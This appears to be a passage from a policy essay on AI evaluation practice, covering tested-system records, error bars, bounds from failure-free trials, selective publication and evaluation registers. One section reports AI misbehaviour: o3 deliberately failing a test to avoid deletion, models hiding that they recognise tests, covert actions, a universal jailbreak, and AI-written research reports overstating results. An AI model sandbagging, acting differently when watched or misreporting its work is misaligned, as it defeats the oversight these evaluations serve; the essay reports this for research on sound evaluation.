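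Companies may object that records reveal trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reports that this concern is also behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts to control what evaluators publish. Some fields could be sensitive, such as an unreleased system prompt or an internal tool. But a competitor can't learn anything useful about the weights from their hash, and knowing that a test used 10 million tokens per attempt won't help anyone build a better model. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive parts, and the public record should mark each redacted field.

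A detailed record could also help people cheat. Even an honest developer might train on published tasks that end up in text it collects from the internet, and the model could then score well without having the general ability the tasks are meant to measure. AISI describes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and techniques for getting around safeguards.

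An evaluator can also publish the hash of a private set of tasks, which reveals nothing about the questions but lets an auditor confirm later that the evaluator didn't change them. A developer might still tune its model to a scaffold or tools that it knows evaluators will use. An evaluator could check for this by running some of the tasks with a second, unpublished scaffold and seeing whether the score drops sharply. It would have to leave that scaffold's details out of the public record.

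### A specimen record

Suppose an invented evaluator called Harbour Lane tests Tern 3, an unreleased model from an invented developer called Northlake. Harbour Lane gives the model 40 capture-the-flag tasks and five attempts at each. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can Tern 3 find hidden flags in simulated company networks without human help? |
| Checkpoint | tern3-rc2, 8-bit weights; Northlake supplied and signed the hash, which begins 7c1e40b9 |
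| Dates and endpoint | 9–13 November 2026; Northlake's private test server, with no router |
| System prompt | Harbour Lane's own, 212 words; full text in the appendix |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; maximum of 32,000 tokens per reply |
| Reasoning and budget | "High" effort; 10 million tokens per attempt; 31 failed attempts ran out of tokens |
| Scaffold | FlagRunner 2.3, commit 9f3ab27 |
| Tools and network | Command line and Python; access to the target network but not the internet |
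| Safeguards | Northlake reduced the model's refusals and turned off all filters |
| Attempts | Five per task, 200 in total |
| Tasks and grader | NetFlags 1.4.0, a private set whose hash is public; exact-match script 1.1 |
| Elicitation | Two people worked for eight days on 15 separate practice tasks; they tried six prompts and two scaffolds |
| Human help | No hints; staff restarted four attempts from the beginning after server crashes |
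| Result | 90 of 200 attempts succeeded (45%); the model solved 26 of 40 tasks at least once |
| Evidence kept | All transcripts, including the four crashed runs; 250 answers to 25 fixed prompts for later comparison |
| Withheld from the public | The tasks, and Northlake's method for reducing refusals |
| Not tested | The public version with safeguards; budgets above 10 million tokens |
| Test again if | Northlake trains the model further, or users get better tools or a larger budget |

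A journalist with this record would know not to report that Tern 3 breaks into 45% of networks for any user, because Harbour Lane tested it without safeguards. A rival evaluator would notice that 31 of the 110 failed attempts ran out of tokens, and might start by rerunning those with a larger token budget.

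## How much a result can show

Harbour Lane's record gives Tern 3 a score of 45%, but that number could be misleading in three ways. It depends partly on chance, because the evaluator could have picked other tasks and the model might have done better or worse on another try. Weak elicitation may have hidden some of the model's ability. Breaking into a simulated network may also be easier or harder than breaking into a real one. More trials reduce the error from chance, but not the error from weak elicitation or an unrealistic test.

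### Chance in the tasks and runs

The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new tasks of the same kind. For a pass rate p from n independent trials, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 90 successes in 200 attempts, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 45%, from 38% to 52%.

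That interval is too narrow, because the 200 attempts were not independent. Tern 3 had five attempts at each of 40 tasks, and a model that finds a flag once will often find it again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the attempts at each task and calculating the standard error from those averages. Tern 3 solved 26 tasks at least once and failed the other 14 every time. The correct standard error is between 5.4 and 7.3 points, depending on how its 90 successes were spread across the 26 tasks. The interval is 34% to 56% at its narrowest and 31% to 59% at its widest.

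The same problem arises when tasks resemble each other, for example if ten of them depend on the same software flaw. Clustered standard errors correct for this by measuring how closely scores are correlated within each group of related tasks. Miller calculated clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions.

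Repeating the same tasks makes a result more precise, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, where the questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with one attempt. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so an evaluator who needs more precision than that must add new tasks.

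NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger universe of similar questions. The confidence interval for the broader accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were selected for the test. The broader accuracy is usually the one that matters for safety, since attackers won't limit themselves to Harbour Lane's 40 tasks.

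The usual formula also works badly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The intervals were worse with fewer questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. Common statistics software can calculate both.

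### Comparing two models

Suppose Harbour Lane also tested the previous model, Tern 2, which scored 31%, and each score has a standard error of 6 points. If the two models were tested on different tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points. The 95% margin is about 17 points either way, so the 14-point gap could easily be due to chance.

If both models had the same tasks, a lucky choice of easy tasks would have helped both of them, and much of that luck cancels out. The standard error of the difference becomes

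√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 6 points and the margin falls to about 12, so the 14-point gap is probably real. This improvement is free, but only if the evaluator kept the result of every task for both models.

### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often look for behaviour that should never happen, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring. If a model does this in none of 50 trials, the formula for the standard error gives √(0 × 1/50) = 0, which would mean the evaluator was certain of the true failure rate. A better method is to calculate how high that rate could be before seeing no failures in 50 trials would be very surprising.

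If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation of this bound.

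| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a product with a million conversations a day would fail 100 times daily. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 10 million tokens per trial and an assumed $2 per million tokens, the computing would cost $600,000, which few evaluators can afford for one question about one model.

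The formula assumes the trials are independent. If an evaluator runs 30 scenarios ten times each and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the test has 30 independent trials instead of 300. This raises the upper bound from 1% to 9.5%.

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had gone beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in 0%. Ten independent trials in which Astra stayed within the target would be enough to show an improvement on 48%. But 0% after 50 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 6%, while 0% after 3,000 would be consistent with a rate of only up to 0.1%. A company that reports 0% should therefore give the number of trials next to it. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),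 OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Null and inconclusive results

A null result means that a test found no effect but probably would have if there had been one. If the test could not have settled the question, the result is inconclusive. The same data can be null for one question and inconclusive for another. For example, if a model passes all 50 trials, the result is null for failure rates of 6% or more. It is inconclusive for a rate of 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have a 61% chance of passing all 50.

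Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 39% in 50 trials and 95% in 300. Researchers often aim for a power of at least 80%.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect a test can reliably detect. For a difference between two models, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, it is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. In the comparison of Tern 2 and Tern 3 on the same tasks, that is 2.8 × 6 ≈ 17 points. The observed gap of 14 points was statistically significant, but another test of the same size would miss a true gap of 10 points about 60% of the time. Halving the minimum detectable effect requires four times as many tasks. To detect a gap of 5 points, Harbour Lane would need about 450 tasks instead of 40.

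Evaluators can calculate how small a difference a test can detect before they spend any money. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions under fairly typical assumptions. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 test items, applies a similar calculation to its own leaderboard, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagreed on only 3.6% of the items on average, so the test could reliably detect differences of 3.6 points or more among them. The largest gap was 2.8 points, so their order on the leaderboard is close to meaningless.

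A small measured effect isn't evidence of a small true effect if the test had little power. *JudgeSense* (2026) studies how the wording of a prompt changes the verdicts of AI judges. On one of its tasks, 13 of the 24 judges had too little data to detect an effect as small as the one measured, so the researchers did not report the task as a null result.

Positive controls can also help distinguish the two kinds of result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that used conditions with a known effect to check that the test could detect one. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. An evaluator testing for hacking skill could run the same tasks on a model known to have it. If that model also fails, the tasks or the scaffold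 may be broken, and the new model's failure is inconclusive.

### Weak elicitation and unrealistic tests

Running 10,000 trials with a bad prompt gives a very precise estimate of how well the model does with that prompt, but doesn't correct for the prompt. A bad prompt usually makes the model look weaker than it is, although the international network of government institutes warns that evaluators can also overestimate ability by fitting their prompts too closely to the test.

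Published academic results can fall far behind what AI can do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine and law, and for 12,668 of them measured the gap between the tested model and the best one available at the time. The median gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. They had to estimate the test date for many papers, and the gap was only a third as large among the 746 that gave one. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. A negative result in such a paper may therefore show only what an older model couldn't do with reasoning turned off.

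The third source of error is the gap between the test and real use. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, to show how this gap limits the claims a score can support. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but weaker evidence about other sciences or open-ended questions, and little evidence of general reasoning.

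People also use AI systems in ways that test designers don't expect. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, compare this to medicine, where some side effects appear only after a drug reaches people whom the trials hardly covered. Reports to an American database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, and health officials then changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI developers similarly need to keep monitoring models after release, because no realistic number of tests beforehand will reveal every rare failure.

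### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It becomes a problem when the model behaves differently as a result. The model might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or act more cooperatively than it would in real use.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 project in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

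The same project provides some of the best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that researchers edited o3's reasoning. Removing thoughts about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour.

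Models don't always disclose that they recognize a test. O'Brien reports that in UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic found signs of awareness in the internal activity of another model, Mythos Preview, in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. An evaluator who can read only the written reasoning may therefore miss most cases where a model recognizes a test.

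However, recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that the awareness models expressed had limited effect on their behaviour. Awareness is also hard to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows that prompts that bring out one model's awareness very well may do little better than chance on another. The size of the effect probably depends heavily on the model and the test, so evaluators should measure it each time.

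A clean result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure, but recognised 80% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 60 trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 4.9%. If recognising a test only halves the failure rate, the bound is about 1.7%. If the model recognised every test and always behaved well when it did, even a million clean trials would provide no evidence about how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test.

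Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but a capable model may still notice small differences from real use. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested in two of its models and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools, along with access to models' internal activity and full reasoning. Apollo would benefit from this access, but its argument is sound, because an evaluator with only black-box access could not have run either experiment.

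### Insufficient evidence as a verdict

Evaluators may feel pressure to pass a model when they have found nothing wrong with it, but doing so lets a developer improve the model's chances by allowing less testing. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time. It has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, but a 67% chance of getting through 20.

A third verdict, "insufficient evidence", removes this advantage. The evaluator decides before testing which failure rate it needs to rule out, and what access and how many trials that requires. If the limit is 1%, 20 trials without a failure can't produce a pass, because they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The developer can get a pass only by allowing more trials.

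Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model said so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments. Reporting that no misalignment was found would have been true but much more reassuring than the evidence justified.

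UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 supports different conclusions about two versions of the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards across many kinds of requests. That was an adverse result for the version they tested. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI's evidence was therefore insufficient to judge that version, though OpenAI's account may well be correct.

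Developers could reasonably object that an evaluator can always ask for one more test. A good answer is to set achievable requirements in advance. An evaluator who demands proof that a model fails less than once in a billion conversations will never approve anything. The evaluator should also explain what is missing, whether that is 280 more trials, the final safeguards or a way to make the model less aware that it is being tested. A company or regulator might still decide on a limited, closely monitored release, but neither could cite the evaluation as showing that the model was safe.

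### How often evaluations state uncertainty

Most published evaluations leave out simple error bars. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks released between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, though practice may have improved since. Developers' reports have a similar problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, concludes from earlier research that reports of dangerous-capability tests often fail to convey the tests' limitations and the resulting uncertainty.

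Critics worry that error bars give false comfort, because the larger errors may not be statistical. A report of "45%, plus or minus 1" looks scientific even if a better scaffold would have doubled the score.

The choice of AI judge is one source of error that the usual standard error formula ignores. Two judges may consistently disagree about what counts as a success, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that collecting more test items doesn't reduce this disagreement. Suppose the choice of judge typically shifts a score by 4 points. With 20,000 independent answers and a score of 45%, the simple standard error is only 0.35 points, so the evaluator would report a margin of error of 0.7 points, when the real margin, including the choice of judge, is about 8 points.

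*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found this problem in real data. In its safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. On data from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the amount of data grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that the judge had biased.

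Leaving out an error bar is worse than including one, although critics are right that error bars can mislead. An error bar from sampling shows the minimum total uncertainty, which is often enough to reject a claim. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that gaps of less than 3 percentage points on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark with 500 prompts, were within the noise. Readers can therefore dismiss a claim that rests on a 2-point gap on that benchmark without first debating judges or elicitation.

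Evaluators can prevent most of the false confidence an interval creates by stating what it covers. If the standard error is 6 points, Harbour Lane could report that Tern 3 succeeded in 45% of attempts, with a 95% interval of 33% to 57% that covers random variation in the choice of tasks and between runs. It could add that the interval doesn't cover the effect of the token limit or any difference between its simulated networks and real ones. It can't reliably estimate that difference until someone compares the two.

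## Why null and adverse results should be published

Harbour Lane's interval describes the uncertainty in one test of Tern 3, but readers also need to know what other tests found. Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they turned out. It can mislead people even when every published result is true.

Suppose 20 teams each test whether a new system prompt makes a model more honest, when in fact it does nothing. Each team uses the usual threshold for statistical significance, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance that at least one team finds a significant effect is

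1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Suppose 20 teams test for an effect that doesn't exist, and one finds it by chance. If only that team publishes, the public record consists of one honestly reported but wrong conclusion. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) explains his worst case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance.

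Selective publication can also distort the evidence from safety tests. Suppose a model disables its monitoring in 2% of trials, and ten evaluators run 50 independent trials each. About four of them will see no failures. If only those four publish, readers can add up 200 clean trials and calculate that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%, which is wrong even though none of the four evaluators made a mistake.

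### Reporting the best of several attempts

A developer can also mislead people by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the published score will be about 3 points too high by chance. With 27 versions, it will be about 4 points too high.

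The variants can also be different test setups for the same model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies this calculation to all the choices that go into a test, and cites research in which prompt formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. A developer that tries ten formats and reports the best result gets a similar benefit without training more models.

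The gain is smaller if the variants answer the same questions, because they share some of the luck. If their scores have a correlation of r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows that this correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family of closely related models, it was 0.90 across all the individual answers but only 0.46 for the average score that a leaderboard would rank. That average gave equal weight to a large test and a small one, and most of the random variation came from the small one. With ten variants, a correlation of 0.90 would reduce the 3-point gain to 1 point, while 0.46 would reduce it to 2.3.

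Luck inflates the top score even when nobody hides results. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks with public results for 173 models. Two models tied for first at 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. After adjusting for the smaller sets, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' scores. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

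Xu and colleagues could correct for this because they could see the results for all 173 models. If a company tests 27 models in private and publishes one score, nobody outside the company can make the same correction.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies were testing multiple private variants of their models on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick came second. A company could see how each variant did and publish only the score of the one it chose. The researchers analysed about 2 million of the leaderboard's comparisons between models. They also collected a random sample from January to March 2025 and worked out which companies owned the anonymous models in it. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and Google had ten. The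 researchers found none from academic laboratories.

To measure how much luck affected scores, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models from other developers in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The researchers disclosed that several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and therefore an interest in how the leaderboard treats smaller companies.

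The leaderboard's operators disputed much of the study in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They point out that any company could test private variants under a policy public since March 2024. They also say that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

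The two sides also disagree widely about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The experiment with identical copies suggests a gain between these estimates. Its intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain roughly 21 points. With more votes per copy, the gain would be smaller.

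A company announces its LMArena score on launch day, when the inflation is largest and the most people are paying attention. LMArena's best argument is that the inflation fades as new people vote. If a model was lucky by 15 points in its first 3,000 votes, another 12,000 votes would reduce the error in its overall score to about 3 points, but those votes come after the announcement.

The platform, now called Arena, has changed some of its rules since then. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the score of a model that a company tested privately stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after its release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. To get a score at launch for an unreleased model, a company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical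 model.

These rules deal with much of the inflation, but Arena still lets companies test several private variants and shares the results only with them, so readers can't see how many variants a company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

Yang and Chen suggest a way to assess a claim without knowing how many hidden variants the developer tried. They calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being good evidence that it was ahead. On an older public leaderboard, they found that the third-placed model's lead over the next one would stop being good evidence if the developer had tried three or more variants, under their assumptions about how similar the variants were. Of 394 leads over the next model down, 391 were too small to be statistically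 significant even with no hidden variants.

Publishing every score still leaves companies with an incentive to submit many entries. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a company can improve its chance of having the top model by publicly submitting copies of the same model, since each copy is another chance at a lucky score. They propose that companies rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict a company's ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company ranks model A above its copy B, and the votes give A 1290 and B 1300. Both then get 1290, so the company gains nothing from B's luck.

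### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Selective reporting is usually hard to study because nobody has a list of the unpublished results. American drug regulation is an exception. A company seeking approval for a drug must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the main outcome each will measure, and later give the agency all the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published.

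| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of 51 published antidepressant trials, 48 (94%) reported positive results, but only 51% of the trials in the FDA's files were positive. The drugs still worked better than placebo on average in the full set, but the published trials overstated the benefit by about a third (0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31).

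The 11 trials in the fourth column are a warning for AI evaluators, because publishing a trial didn't make its report reliable. Each article presented a positive finding as if it had been the main outcome. Nine left out the planned main outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence. Readers could not have noticed this without the plan in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

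Scientific journals began to require trial registration in 2005, and a 2007 American law required companies to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) then repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. It found that the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and that the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved. The rules may have helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs is a small sample. Selective publication also continued. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, journals had published the two positive trials but none of the five negative ones.

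Psychologists have tried another solution, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the question and method and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* compares 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may come from the choice of topics, since researchers might prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt. But psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so selective reporting probably explains a lot of the gap.

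There is no file like the FDA's for AI, so nobody can calculate how many results are missing. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea for one kind of evaluation, studies of how much AI helps people with a task. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 of these studies. Researchers had published nine, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Paskov and colleagues found their first interviewees through published studies, so the true unpublished share may be higher. It isn't known whether the unpublished studies had different results.

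### Three published negative results

Some evaluators do publish negative results, and three recent examples show how useful these can be. The first is a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work that could be relevant to making a virus. Models already did very well on written biology tests, so people worried that AI could turn amateurs into competent virologists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. Their preregistered main outcome was completing a whole series of tasks.

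Four people in the AI group (5.2%) managed this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the models had not substantially increased novices' success, though they might have helped a little.

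This trial weakened the argument that a high score on written questions means a model can make a novice dangerous. It also shows why null results need careful wording. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate, and by a rough calculation it could reliably have detected only a rise to more than 20%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect on completing the whole series, but inconclusive about a moderate one.

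METR ran the second study, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Paskov and colleagues cite this study to show why "uplift study" is a misleading name, since access to AI doesn't always improve performance.

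The result was a strong reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, but it was about early-2025 tools. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, programmers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less, which was also uncertain. METR warned that the follow-up probably underestimated the benefit, because many programmers had avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and it decided to change the experiment's design. If METR had published only the follow-up, readers might have thought the programmers' estimates of 20% had been right.

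In the third example, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently developed. The first two models had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which is useful to know for anyone who plans to rely on research reports written by AI.

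Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. These models already had information about the human method, so their improvement could have come from that information, greater ability or both. A headline such as "AI can't invent training methods" would have left out what a reader needs to interpret the result. A result like this needs a date and a tested-object record that also states whether the model could have learned the answer during training. Otherwise, a later evaluator might compare the old and new scores and mistake a remembered answer for greater ability.

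### A plan, a register and a duty to report

The antidepressant studies suggest which remedies AI evaluation needs. Turner and colleagues could identify missing and altered results because the FDA had a list of the trials, a plan for each one and all the results. AI evaluators could set up something similar in four steps.

The first step is to register a plan before testing. Kalkar and colleagues want the plan to identify the question, the system version, its intended use, the people it might affect, the methods, and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. An evaluator can change the plan but has to record and explain the change. If Harbour Lane planned to report how many of 40 tasks Tern 3 solved and then noticed that the model was unusually good at guessing passwords, it could report both findings, but it would have to label the second as exploratory so that readers know it may have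 been picked from many possible findings.

A plan for testing an unreleased model may need to stay secret for a while. The evaluator could publish only a hash of the plan, then reveal the plan itself when the developer releases the model. But an evaluator could register ten plans this way and reveal only the one that matched the results. To prevent this, the register has to show how many hidden plans each evaluator has filed and require the evaluator to reveal all of them eventually.

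The second step is a public register of evaluations that have begun. Each entry would appear when scored testing starts, before anyone knows the result, and would give the evaluator, the general subject and an expected finishing date. The developer's name could stay sealed until release. Suppose the register lists 12 evaluations of a model and the developer's system card mentions seven. Readers could then ask what the other five found, and a regulator could demand the answer.

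Deciding which tests must be registered is difficult. Developers run huge numbers of small tests while training a model, and registering each one would be pointless. A sensible starting point would be every third-party evaluation and the internal tests a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer could still run a private trial and register only the tests it expected to pass, but an embedded evaluator with access to the company's testing logs would have a good chance of noticing this.

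The third step is to require evaluators to report the outcome of every registered evaluation by a deadline, whether it is positive, null, adverse or inconclusive. An evaluator that stopped early would report when and why. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, a position paper from the research group TAIRC, recommends a short, searchable record instead of a full paper. The record would describe the claim, the system, the conditions, the uncertainty, other possible explanations and any decision that followed. If a later version of the model fixes a problem, the evaluator would add an update and leave the original finding in place.

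The fourth step is tiered publication, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. Kalkar and colleagues propose these tiers:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The company and the body that oversees evaluators | The full report, including confidential evidence |
| A regulator or court, if the company needs to fix something | The full report, under the same security rules |
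| People resolving a dispute | The parts that concern the dispute |
| Businesses that use the model | Findings about their own use of it, without the developer's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous findings combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits |

The company could correct a problem or dispute a finding, and the evaluator would then retest the system. Unresolved disagreements would stay in the record.

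The public tier should include more than an overall result. A result as vague as "met the requirements" wouldn't let readers distinguish 20 clean trials from 3,000. The tier should also give the number of trials, the size of the effect, its uncertainty interval and a redacted record of the tested system. The anonymous tier may not be very anonymous, since there are only a few frontier developers and most people in the field could guess which one had a particular problem.

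A duty to report null and adverse results won't work if a contract lets the developer block publication. The duty would therefore need to take priority over confidentiality clauses, either by law or as a condition that evaluators insist on before they start.

### Objections to publishing

Some results could help people do harm. Evaluators can usually remove the dangerous details, including any that would help an attacker rule out laboratory approaches that don't work. But even the finding that a model's biological safeguards fail shows attackers which model to target, which can justify delaying publication until the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. A delay makes less sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Once the people who can reduce the danger have had a short advance warning, withholding the finding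 mostly keeps users from learning about the problem.

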